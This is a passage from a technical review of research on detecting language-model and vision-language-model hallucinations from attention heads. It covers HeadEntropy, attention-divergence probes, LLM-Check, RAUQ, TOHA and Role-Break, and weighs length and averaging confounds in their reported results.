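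The second theorem gives a tighter bound when each head's output carries more information about the correct word. Li and colleagues take this to favour heads with a consistent focus, but informative heads can attend to different things. One head could recognise a bus by its wheels and another by its windows. The proof also replaces the heads' joint information with the sum of what each head carries alone. If two heads carry the same single bit, their joint information is one bit but the sum is two, so the sum overstates how informative redundant heads are.

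### The evidence from text-only models

The closest text-only study compares disagreement with hallucination rather than predictive entropy. *AggTruth* (Matys, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models that answered questions about a supplied passage or summarised it. GPT-4o labelled the tokens that were unfaithful to the passage, and its labels agreed fairly well with a human expert's on 75 samples (a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then measured how far each head's attention to the passage was from its layer's average, in overlapping windows of eight tokens, and counted a window as hallucinated if it contained any hallucinated token.

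For most of the models and datasets, the distance from the average was higher in text without hallucinations. This is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found for images. It fits another idea that Matys and colleagues tested, that heads become more alike when a model produces unreliable text because it has no clear focus.

The two results may conflict partly because the researchers treated attention outside the source differently. Li and colleagues rescaled each head's attention to the image, while Matys and colleagues kept all attention outside the passage as one extra entry. The table compares between-head divergence under the two treatments for two heads, with two source tokens and one entry for everything else.

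| Head 1 | Head 2 | Divergence with the extra entry | Divergence after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.10, 0.50) | (0.10, 0.40, 0.50) | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| (0.09, 0.01, 0.90) | (0.01, 0.09, 0.90) | 0.037 | 0.368 |

In the second row, the heads give less attention to the source and divide that attention less evenly. The divergence falls by more than half under one treatment and almost doubles under the other. Matys and colleagues also found that total attention to the passage was higher in text without hallucinations. That increase would raise their distance measure even if the heads divided the attention in the same way.

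Their classifier results suggest that disagreement adds little predictive information beyond total attention. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on question answering and tested on news summaries had an AUROC of 0.722 with the distance measure and 0.700 with total attention to the passage. For a classifier trained on summaries and tested on question answering, the scores were 0.853 and 0.850. These classifiers weight each head separately, so they can work even if disagreement neither rises nor falls overall.

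The name of a measure can suggest more evidence than there is. The "attention divergence" in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* compares each head with a uniform pattern over $n$ tokens, not with other heads:

$$\mathrm{KL}(a^h \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log n - \mathrm{Ent}(a^h)$$

This is within-head entropy with the sign reversed and a constant added. Two heads with identical patterns can both have a high score.

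The mutual information that Kim and colleagues measured by masking heads does track predictive entropy on CoQA, but it compares whole predictions rather than individual heads. They also found that when a prediction depended on only a few heads, uncertainty was higher on the datasets that supply a text but lower when the models answered from memory. Even a measure based on the heads' effects on the output therefore has no fixed relation to uncertainty across tasks.

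## Does the attention spread inside each head predict errors?

Several error detectors, including the "attention divergence" described earlier, measure how widely each attention head spreads its attention. They use hundreds of heads, but they score each head separately before averaging or otherwise combining the scores, so they do not measure disagreement between heads.

The spread of attention inside each head predicts errors, in some models quite well. But studies disagree about whether wrong answers come with attention that is too diffuse or too concentrated.

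### How easily an attention pattern moves

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, propose a detector called HeadEntropy. It starts from a question about training: if a head's attention scores change slightly, how much do its weights change? For a head with scores $s_j$ and weights $a_j$, the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_i} = a_i(1-a_i), \qquad \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = -a_i a_j \quad (i \ne j)$$

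These rates form a matrix $J$, the Jacobian. Its trace, the sum of the entries on its diagonal, describes how movable the whole pattern is. Because the weights add up to 1, the trace reduces to

$$\mathrm{tr}(J) = \sum_i a_i(1-a_i) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2$$

The trace is also the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to the attention weights are different. It rises with the 2-Rényi entropy, $-\log\sum_i a_i^2$, which is closely related to the Shannon entropy used elsewhere to measure within-head entropy. Computing the trace requires only the attention weights, with no training step.

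The middle row of the table uses the weights from the earlier "Paris is in" example.

| Attention weights | Sum of squares | tr(J) | Change in the first weight if its score rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) | 0.727 | 0.273 | +0.013 |
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.333 | 0.667 | +0.023 |

The trace depends less on length than Shannon entropy does. A head that spreads its attention evenly has a trace of 0.9 over 10 tokens and 0.999 over 1,000, while its entropy triples. Attention sinks are still a problem, because a head that gives the first token a weight of 0.84 has a trace of at most 0.294, however it divides the rest. An idle head can therefore have as low a trace as one that attends to a crucial fact.

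### Why sharp patterns might go with correct answers

Ostmeier and colleagues argue that a correct answer depends on associations that training has reinforced. Further training would barely change the attention patterns that carry those associations, so these patterns should have a small trace. Training could still reshape a diffuse pattern, and an answer that depends on many diffuse patterns is less likely to have support in the training data. Searching the training data for each answer would test this directly, but few developers release that data, and the search would be far too slow.

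In their example, a parent asks whether a 24 kg child can have a 500 mg aspirin tablet for a fever. The model calculates a dose of about 250 mg from the child's weight. The arithmetic is right, but the advice is dangerous because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in feverish children. In their account, the heads that connect weight to dose are sharp because the pattern is common in medical text, but the attention that would connect the same weight to the warning is still diffuse.

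To test the argument, the researchers used five checkpoints from the training of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. At each checkpoint, they gave the model 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers and recorded the probability of each answer and the trace of every head. For each of the four steps between checkpoints, they counted the tenth of questions whose answers gained the most probability as learned, the bottom tenth as unlearned, and the rest as a control group.

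On learned questions, the trace was lower than the control group's at every step, and it fell further the more the model had learned. The difference is very unlikely to be chance ($p = 1.8 \times 10^{-12}$), but the pooled difference was only −0.0035 on a scale from 0 to almost 1. On unlearned questions, the trace changed about as much as the control group's. This fits the prediction that only learning lowers the trace. However, if sharpness tracked knowledge closely, one might expect the attention patterns to loosen as an answer becomes less probable.

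An attention pattern can also be hard to move without having settled on the right token. A head with 99% of its weight on a misleading word has a trace of about 0.02, and training would struggle to correct it because the softmax barely responds there. Vaswani and colleagues scaled down attention scores to avoid this problem. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. The trace describes how a pattern responds to a given change in its scores, but the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they do not measure. They therefore present the link to training as a motivation for their score.

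### HeadEntropy's results

The simplest version, which needs no training, averages the trace over the tokens in one section of the text, such as the answer, then over all heads, and treats a higher value as a sign of error. Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on five models and five datasets covering trivia, questions that require combining several passages, medical multiple choice, fact-checking and mathematics. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the reference answer, label or option.

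The average AUROC was 0.736. Scores varied widely between datasets, from 0.632 for fact-checking to 0.879 for mathematics, and even more between models:

| Model | HeadEntropy, untrained | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.815 | 0.580 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.821 | 0.628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.800 | 0.576 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.733 | 0.706 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.536 | 0.723 |

HeadEntropy leads overall partly because three of the five models are from the Qwen3 family. On the other two, it averages 0.63, compared with 0.71 for predictive entropy. On Llama-3.1-8B, HeadEntropy is barely better than guessing.

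Llama is the only one of the five models that does not write out its reasoning before answering, and Ostmeier and colleagues leave open why its result is weak. Response length may be part of the reason. They limited responses to 768 tokens and removed truncated ones only from the probes' training data. In the evaluation, a response that reached the limit before giving an answer would count as wrong, and its last tokens would also have an unusually long text to attend to. On the medical questions, where HeadEntropy had an AUROC of 0.806, the two smaller Qwen3 models wrote more than 500 tokens of reasoning on average. The trace is not very sensitive to length, so length is unlikely to explain the whole result, but they did not test for it in their ablations.

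Ostmeier and colleagues also trained a probe that gives each head its own weight. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, it had an average AUROC of 0.867, practically the same as a probe on the model's hidden states (0.868). The probe also worked on Llama-3.1-8B, with 0.879 on trivia and 0.858 on multi-passage questions. The spread inside Llama's heads therefore does carry information about errors, but a plain average loses most of it, presumably because some heads become more diffuse on wrong answers and others less. (Averaging over heads also hides the signal that RAUQ uses.)

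On unfamiliar datasets, the probe beat the untrained average by only 0.001, so almost everything it had learned about individual heads was specific to the original data. The paper's abstract reports that the untrained average matched a hidden-state probe on new datasets, but the appendix lists that probe at only 0.62. The near-tie therefore seems to be with HeadEntropy's own probe.

### Distance from a uniform pattern

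In *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, Gijs van Dijk (2026) measures how concentrated each head's attention is by its divergence from a uniform pattern. Over $T$ tokens, this divergence is $\log T$ minus the within-head entropy. The weights (0.844, 0.114, 0.042) have a within-head entropy of 0.524, and $\log 3$ is 1.099, so the divergence is 0.575.

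Van Dijk averages each head's divergence over the answer and feeds the averages to a logistic regression probe with a lasso penalty, which pushes most of the heads' weights to zero. The probe predicts whether the answer is correct, as judged by text matching, the chosen letter or the final number. The AUROCs come from questions held out from the same dataset:

| Dataset | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | Mistral-7B |
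|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA (multi-passage questions) | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

These are strong results for a method that needs only one run of the model. But Van Dijk tested each probe only on the dataset it was trained on, and HeadEntropy's probe lost 0.131 when tested on a dataset it had not been trained on. The lasso also did not select any single head for all four datasets.

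The probe does not depend on a few special heads. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.2-3B, a version of the probe that used all heads had an AUROC of 0.858. Van Dijk removed the heads with the largest weights from the probe's inputs, leaving the language model itself unchanged. The AUROC was 0.853 without the top 10 and 0.872 without the top 50. Removing all the middle layers lowered it only to 0.844. Many heads seem to carry overlapping information about errors, so a large weight in the probe does not show that the information comes from that head in particular.

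Some of that information is present before the model starts to answer. A probe that used only the attention within the prompt had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.871 for the answer alone. The prompt-only score may reflect how hard or unusual the question is, since no answer exists at that point.

Van Dijk also checked whether simpler properties could predict correctness. The number of digits in the output and final punctuation had AUROCs close to chance (0.48 and 0.54). Answer length had an AUROC of 0.36, so treating shorter answers as more likely to be right would give 0.64. Length alone cannot account for the AUROC of 0.858, but it may contribute, because the divergence depends on length. A head that attends to a single token has a divergence of $\log T$, which rises from 3.69 at 40 tokens to 4.09 at 60. Comparing right and wrong answers of equal length would show how much the attention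 signal adds to length, which testing length by itself does not.

### How much each token attends to itself

An older score uses only one weight from each row of the attention pattern. Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues, in *LLM-Check* (2024), average the logarithm of the weight that each token gives to itself. For a text of $m$ tokens and a layer of $H$ heads, the attention score (a different quantity from the scores that enter the softmax) is

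$$\mathrm{AS} = \frac{1}{mH}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log a^h_{ii}$$

If the three tokens of a short text attend to themselves with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 in a single head, the score is the average of the natural logarithms of those weights, (0 − 0.693 − 2.303)/3, or about −1. The formula comes from the determinant of the attention matrix. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the matrix has only zeros above its diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal weights.

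The score is a poor measure of spread. A head that puts nearly all its weight on the previous token is sharply focused, but its score is very low because it puts almost no weight on the current token.

Sriramanan and colleagues found that the attention score of one layer of Llama-2-7B detected hallucinated passages with an AUROC of 0.72. Human annotators had checked the passages for false statements, and a passage counted as hallucinated if it contained any. On human-annotated summaries of news articles, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.64. Results also varied widely from one layer to the next. Later tests have been mixed. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (2025) reports AUROCs of roughly 0.49 to 0.67 for Llama-3.1-8B on six question-answering datasets. In the HeadEntropy comparison, the attention score had the second-highest average, 0.685, but was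 at chance on Llama-3.1-8B.

Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, offer an explanation for such differences. They wrote simple questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events and word counts, then damaged the correct answers in controlled ways and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B. These AUROCs are for the best layer, with all three subjects mixed:

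| Type of damage | AUROC of the attention score |
|---|---|
| Answer to a different question | 0.96 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 |
| Wrong number | 0.60 |
| Answer repeated with contradictory numbers | 0.08 |

The score detected irrelevant answers well but plain factual errors poorly. Within a single subject, it detected the largest factual errors with AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.86, but its typical value differed so much between subjects that mixing them hid most of the signal. Yeats and colleagues largely solved this by comparing each answer with copies that had slightly different numbers, which raised the AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.55 to 0.89. The comparison requires someone to locate the answer and supply plausible alternatives, which is easy for numbers and harder for ordinary prose.

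The second and fourth rows look like an effect of length. If heads spread their attention evenly, the score is −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −3.64 for one of 100, because each later token divides its attention among more tokens and leaves less for itself. Shortening an answer would therefore raise the score and repeating it would lower it, whether or not the content is true.

### Diffuse or over-concentrated attention?

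Ostmeier and colleagues predict that errors coincide with diffuse attention. Van Dijk hypothesizes that errors can occur either with near-uniform attention, when a model cannot identify where to attend, or with attention highly concentrated on misleading tokens, when it is wrong but confident. The measurements support the second pattern more clearly. Wrong answers had higher divergence from uniform attention at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles, with the largest gap at the 99th, which means their attention was extremely concentrated more often.

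Both findings can be true, because HeadEntropy averages over heads and tokens while van Dijk compares extremes. Suppose a head's divergence from uniform is 2 at all five tokens of a correct answer, while on a wrong answer it is 1.5 at four tokens and 3.5 at the fifth. The average falls from 2 to 1.9, so attention looks more diffuse on the wrong answer, but the maximum rises from 2 to 3.5. Length could also explain part of van Dijk's result, since wrong answers tended to be longer and longer texts allow higher divergence.

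Differences between models are harder to reconcile. Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, compared attention on correct and hallucinated answers to questions from TruthfulQA and from Google searches. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and manual checks of 100 prompts put its accuracy between 87% and 92%, depending on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention was more diffuse on hallucinated answers, and the current token tended to get less weight. In Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, attention entropy hardly changed, but most heads gave more weight to the current token, especially in later layers.

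This is almost the reverse of the HeadEntropy results, in which spread predicted errors well for Qwen3-32B and hardly at all for Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama results may be compatible, because Jalilifard and colleagues judged individual heads by statistical significance, and with thousands of answers even a slight difference can be significant. That does not explain the conflicting results for Qwen3-32B. The studies used different questions and labels, and Jalilifard and colleagues computed entropy over the whole attention matrix, a measure that grows with the number of tokens. Until someone applies both measures to the same answers, the direction of the effect in these models remains uncertain.

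The attention score has a similar problem. Yeats and colleagues associate higher self-attention with hallucination, but *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) treats high self-attention as a sign of coherent reasoning and weakened self-attention as a possible sign of hallucination. A detector can handle both cases if it learns from labelled examples whether high or low scores indicate hallucination. If this is fixed in advance, the detector may rank answers backwards on a new model.

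The type of task matters too. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) computed the entropy of each head's attention at the last token of an answer and averaged it over the heads in a layer. When the prompt included a passage with the relevant facts, higher entropy in the first layer identified hallucinated answers with AUROCs from 0.866 to 0.941 in three models. On three datasets without such a passage, the best of three tested layers gave AUROCs of only 0.489 to 0.774. Aiersilan suggests that heads concentrate on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer.

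The high figures call for caution because the benchmark supplied both the true and the false answers, so the models did not generate the hallucinations themselves. First-layer heads also receive only the tokens and their positions, so their entropy may reflect surface differences between the two sets of answers, such as length or shared wording. The test therefore provides little evidence about how attention changes when a model makes its own mistake.

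### Attention entropy and predictive entropy

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3 models learn mathematical reasoning through reinforcement learning. It reports a correlation of −0.1926 between attention entropy and predictive entropy over 97,995 tokens. Attention was slightly more concentrated where the next token was less certain, the opposite of what we would expect if diffuse attention were a form of doubt. The relationship is also weak, since attention entropy would explain less than 4% of the variance in predictive entropy.

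Li and colleagues averaged the attention patterns of all heads in one layer, computed the entropy of that average, and divided it by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens. Their measure therefore combines within-head entropy with between-head divergence. The two parts could relate differently to predictive entropy, or even in opposite directions, and the correlation would not show it. The measure also covers only one layer, so other layers or individual heads might correlate more strongly with uncertainty.

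The kinds of token that combine high and low values make the weak correlation easier to understand. Li and colleagues divided the tokens of each response at the median of both entropies:

| | Concentrated attention | Diffuse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Low predictive entropy | "number", "equation", "because" | "divide", "minus", "possible" |
| High predictive entropy | "Maybe", "Wait", "First" | "However", parts of formulas |

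When a model starts a new step, it could plausibly write "Wait", "Maybe" or something else, so its predictive entropy is high even though its attention is concentrated. The model can also predict a word such as "minus" easily while attending to many parts of the calculation.

Training on tokens with high attention entropy also had a different effect from training on tokens with high predictive entropy. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on the 20% of tokens with the highest attention entropy, five of eight runs collapsed, and the average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 22.1%. Training only on the 20% with the highest predictive entropy gave an average of 34.35%, almost the same as the 34.39% from training on every token.

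## Does the signal lie in the amount of spread or in which heads change?

In HeadEntropy, a plain average over heads barely beat guessing on Llama-3.1-8B, but a probe that weighted each head separately worked well on the same model. An average hides which heads changed. The detectors RAUQ, TOHA and Role-Break keep some or all of that information.

### RAUQ follows one head in each layer

In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VII. The model's answer was a falcon, but the correct answer is gloves and a dagger. In layer 29, most heads gave little weight to the previous token throughout the answer. Head 25 gave it a lot of weight, except at "falcon", where the weight dropped sharply.

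A drop like this makes the head more like its neighbours, so it can lower the variance across heads, as in the earlier example of a head that stops performing its role.

One example cannot show that the error explains the drop, since such a head might also attend elsewhere at the start of any new noun. Vazhentsev and colleagues therefore compared whole answers to TruthfulQA questions. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 with AlignScore, an automatic measure of agreement with the reference answer, and compared correct answers (above 0.9) with incorrect ones (below 0.1). The head that attended most to the previous token did so clearly more in correct answers. When they averaged over all heads in the layer, the difference disappeared. Attention to the token two places back differed less, and attention further back hardly differed.

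RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) turns this pattern into a score. For an answer of $N$ tokens, it picks the head in each layer with the highest average attention to the previous token:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h}\ \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N} a^{h}_{i,i-1}$$

It repeats this choice for every answer and needs no labelled examples. It then combines the head's weights with the probability $p_i$ of each token:

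$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha\,p_i + (1-\alpha)\,a^{h^{*}}_{i,i-1}\,c_{i-1}$$

The constant $\alpha$ is 0 for summaries and 0.2 for other tasks. A layer's uncertainty is the average of $-\log c_i$ over the answer, and the final score is the highest value among a set of middle layers.

Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and the chosen head always gives the previous token a weight of 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the first three values of $c_i$ are 0.900, 0.756 and 0.664. If the weight at the third token is 0.1 instead, $c_3$ falls to 0.240, although the token's probability is still 0.9. $c_4$ is then 0.334 instead of 0.605, because the formula carries low confidence forward.

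### How much does attention contribute?

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured performance with the prediction rejection ratio. They rejected the most uncertain answers step by step, up to half of them, and plotted the average quality of the rest. If $A$ is the area under that curve, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

RAUQ averaged 0.414 across question answering, summarisation and translation with four models, and the probability of the whole sequence came second with 0.307. On this metric, as on the main one in the head-masking study by Kim and colleagues, 0 is chance level and 1 is ideal.

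More than half of that gain comes from summaries, mostly from XSum, a dataset of one-sentence news summaries. RAUQ averaged 0.650 on XSum, compared with 0.069 for sequence probability. On SamSum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, sequence probability was better than RAUQ for all four models.

Length may explain part of the gain. With $\alpha = 0$, the formula multiplies attention weights together and uses only the first token's probability. If the chosen head gives the previous token a constant weight $a$, the layer's uncertainty is

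$$-\log p_1 - \frac{N-1}{2}\log a$$

For $a = 0.8$, the attention term is 2.1 for a summary of 20 tokens and 11.0 for one of 100. The longer summary looks far more uncertain even though the head behaves the same way in both. On XSum with Llama 3.1 8B, removing the recurrence that causes this growth lowered the score from 0.566 to 0.226. The recurrence also gives more weight to early tokens, so length may not fully explain the drop, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not include length as a baseline.

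An independent comparison suggests that they should have. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 estimators, including RAUQ, on three older models. In one of its datasets, RAGTruth, human annotators had marked statements that the supplied text did not support. For Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty estimator. Across all datasets and models, token count was among the seven measures with the highest average AUROC, but RAUQ was not.

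In the original study's ablations, attention improves RAUQ, but by less than the averages over all 12 datasets suggest. With Llama 3.1 8B, those averages are 0.401 for the full method, 0.327 without the recurrence and 0.274 without attention weights. The summary datasets lower the last figure because $\alpha$ is 0 there, which reduces the version without attention to the probability of the first token, a very weak baseline. On the other nine datasets, the full method averages 0.409, compared with 0.379 without the recurrence, 0.317 without attention and 0.358 for ordinary sequence probability.

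Choosing a head adds even less. Vazhentsev and colleagues modified the older attention score from *LLM-Check* to use only the answer's tokens, then to use only selected heads. Selecting heads raised the average over 12 datasets from 0.163 to 0.198, but two of those datasets accounted for almost nine tenths of the increase. On XSum, averaging over all heads gave 0.595, better than selecting heads (0.547) and better than RAUQ.

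### One head or an average inside RAUQ

In *The Map of Misbelief*, Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025) tested RAUQ on two kinds of hallucination. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that lacks support in the training data, such as invented details about something that does not exist, and an intrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the supplied text or goes beyond it. They judged most answers with AlignScore, but for questions about nonexistent things they checked by hand whether the answer was a form of "I don't know."

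Semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of repeated answers, was best at detecting extrinsic hallucinations. It did poorly on intrinsic ones, where versions of RAUQ that averaged attention over the input did best. On passages containing contradictions, for example, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.469 with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.709 for RAUQ and 0.722 for the version with input attention.

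Hajji and colleagues also replaced RAUQ's selected head with the average of all heads in the layer. Across all datasets combined, this raised the AUROC by 0.004 to 0.007 in five of six models and lowered it by 0.006 in the sixth. On the contradictory passages, the selected head did slightly better than the average (0.709 against 0.696).

This may be compatible with the finding that averaging removes the difference between right and wrong answers. Vazhentsev and colleagues made that comparison using attention weights alone, while the full RAUQ score also includes token probabilities, which dominate when the attention weights are small.

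The versions that average over the input show this most clearly. A head's weights add up to at most 1, so its average weight over a 200-token input is at most 0.005. The attention term then almost vanishes, $c_i$ is close to $\alpha p_i$ for every token after the first, and the score becomes roughly

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\log\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The first part is the average log probability of the tokens. The rest depends only on the length of the answer. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0 for a one-token answer and approaches 2.3 as the answer gets longer. Much of the score's success may therefore come from token probability and answer length, even though it seems to measure attention to the input.

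Averaging the previous-token weights over heads has a milder form of the same effect, because most heads give that token little attention. The near-tie between one head and all heads is therefore weak evidence that pooled attention is informative. Hajji and colleagues also tuned $\alpha$ on several of their evaluation benchmarks, which makes small differences between versions harder to trust.

### TOHA and heads that copy

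TOHA looks for responses with weak attention links to the supplied text. Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, treat each head's attention pattern as a graph whose points are tokens. The distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention weight between them, so strong attention makes a short link. Links within the prompt cost nothing. The method finds the cheapest set of links, $F$, that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens. For a response with $m$ tokens, the head's score is

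$$S_h = \frac{1}{m}\,\min_{F}\sum_{(i,j)\in F}\big(1 - a^h_{ij}\big)$$

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first token's strongest link is to a prompt token, with a weight of 0.7, and the second token's strongest link is to the first token, with a weight of 0.6. The links have lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, so the score is 0.35.

One way to connect a response is to link each token to the earlier token it attends to most. $S_h$ uses the set of links with the smallest total distance, where distance is 1 minus the attention weight, so it is never higher than the average of 1 minus those largest weights. A high score therefore requires fairly diffuse attention. The method measures a kind of spread inside each head and does not compare heads, despite the word "divergence" in the paper's title.

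Bazarova and colleagues subtracted each head's average score on supported responses from its average on hallucinated ones. Four heads in Mistral-7B and three in Llama-2-7B had large differences on all three datasets. When they chose heads by attention entropy and other measures instead, the best heads on the question-answering dataset MS MARCO did not transfer to CoQA, another question-answering dataset.

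TOHA uses a small labelled sample to rank heads, keeps at most ten and averages their scores. The sample had 100 responses in the main tests, but 50 worked almost as well. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on SQuAD. TOHA had the best average rank of the nine methods compared.

Many of the heads that TOHA often selects are also among the model's 25 strongest copying heads, which may explain why the same heads recur. A copying head can attend strongly to the words being repeated when a response comes from the supplied text, but it tends to attend to the first token when there is nothing to copy, as the retrieval heads studied by Wu and colleagues did during hallucinations. Attention to the first token does not by itself raise TOHA's score. If that token counts as part of the prompt, an attention weight of 0.9 on it gives a link length of only 0.1. The score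 rises only if the head's strongest links become weaker overall.

Bazarova and colleagues tested the connection with copying by using the four strongest copying heads, without any hallucination labels. Separately, they trained a classifier on the scores of all heads. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model and dataset | Four copying heads, no labels | Up to ten heads, chosen with labels | Classifier on all heads |
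|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Llama-2-7B, MS MARCO | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MS MARCO | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

A few copying heads supply much of the signal, especially in Llama-2-7B. But the classifier that used all heads performed best in every case, so the selected heads missed some of the useful signal. Its advantage may come partly from learning a separate weight for each head, whereas TOHA weights its chosen heads equally.

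### Each head's usual division of attention

Role-Break, from Wang and colleagues' study of vision-language models, compares every head with its own past behaviour. It divides the tokens available to a head into the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own output so far, then adds up the head's attention to each source. A head that gives these sources 10%, 60%, 20% and 10% of its attention has the vector $\pi^h = (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1)$.

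The head's average vector over words that match the image, $\mu^h$, is its usual role. The departure from that role at a new word is

$$r^h_s = \frac{\pi^h_s - \mu^h_s}{\sigma^h_s}$$

where $s$ is one of the four sources and $\sigma^h_s$ is the head's normal variation for that source. If the head usually gives the image 60% of its attention with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a drop to 45% is a departure of −3.

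The main analysis used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on two tasks, captioning and yes-or-no questions about objects. For captioning, the researchers checked the objects in the models' own captions against the photographs' annotations, as CHAIR does. For the questions, they gave the models each answer in turn and labelled the wrong one a hallucination. The yes-or-no results therefore show that the heads respond to a false answer, whether or not the model would have chosen it.

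The heads' usual roles were stable. Estimates from two halves of the data correlated at 0.9999 or higher, and the differences between heads were 98 to 853 times the estimation noise. The ratios are this large partly because averaging over many words reduces the noise. If each average came from 10,000 independent words, a ratio of 100 would mean that heads differ about as much as a single head varies from word to word. Even so, the result confirms that much of the spread between heads comes from lasting differences in role.

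The heads departed from their roles in a consistent way at hallucinated words. The patterns of departure in the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.757 to 0.996. The 10% of heads that departed most in one half accounted for 21% to 33% of the total squared departure in the other, compared with 10% to 12% by chance. Some heads clearly changed more than others, but the remaining 90% still accounted for at least two thirds of the total.

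The researchers then trained a linear probe on the departures of all heads. To find out what it relied on, they shuffled the heads' values within each example, and separately gave a probe only the overall size of the departures. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Input to the probe | LLaVA, captions | LLaVA, yes or no | Qwen, captions | Qwen, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departures of all heads | 0.913 | 0.967 | 0.904 | 0.985 |
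| Same values, heads shuffled | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.742 | 0.905 |
| Overall size only | 0.555 | 0.866 | 0.675 | 0.890 |

Shuffling the numbers across heads keeps every value but loses which head it came from, and it lowered the AUROC by between 0.080 and 0.162. A stricter test compared hallucinated and faithful examples with departures of similar overall size. Size alone was then no better than guessing, but the full pattern still had AUROCs of 0.876 to 0.942. In this case, at least, the probe depends on which heads changed, not just on the total amount of change.

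Single features of attention were much less reliable. The link between hallucination and attention to the image reversed between captions and yes-or-no questions, and within a single task some heads gave the image more attention at hallucinations while others gave it less. In LLaVA's captions, the hallucinated words fell into three groups: those with unusually high attention to the image, those with unusually high attention to the model's own output, and those with unusually low attention to the image. Averaging over heads and words can cancel out these differences.

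Wang and colleagues used six models and four benchmarks to measure the loss from averaging. The next table gives mean AUROCs across the models. The middle row uses each head's divergence from a uniform pattern, the same kind of measure as in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*.

| Input to the probe | POPE (yes or no) | AMBER (yes or no) | M-HalDetect (captions) | COCO (captions) |
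|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to four sources, heads separate | 0.965 | 0.974 | 0.843 | 0.942 |
| Concentration of attention, heads separate | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.811 | 0.923 |
| Attention to four sources, averaged over each layer's heads | 0.901 | 0.895 | 0.769 | 0.839 |

Keeping the heads separate mattered more than the choice of attention measure. Averaging across heads leaves the probe with far fewer inputs, which could explain some of the drop in performance, but the shuffling test avoids that problem because it keeps the number of inputs the same.

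But subtracting each head's usual role made almost no difference. A linear probe can absorb a fixed amount per head into its constant term, so raw attention shares work as well as departures from a baseline. The results support tracking individual heads but do not show that hallucination consists of heads departing from their usual roles. Wang and colleagues say they cannot tell from their evidence whether the changes cause a hallucination, follow from it or are an attempt to correct it.

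The probe also captured more than the model's output uncertainty. On the two caption benchmarks, token probability and predictive entropy had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.60. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that predictive entropy was higher at hallucinated objects in the same model's captions.

### A few special heads or a signal in many

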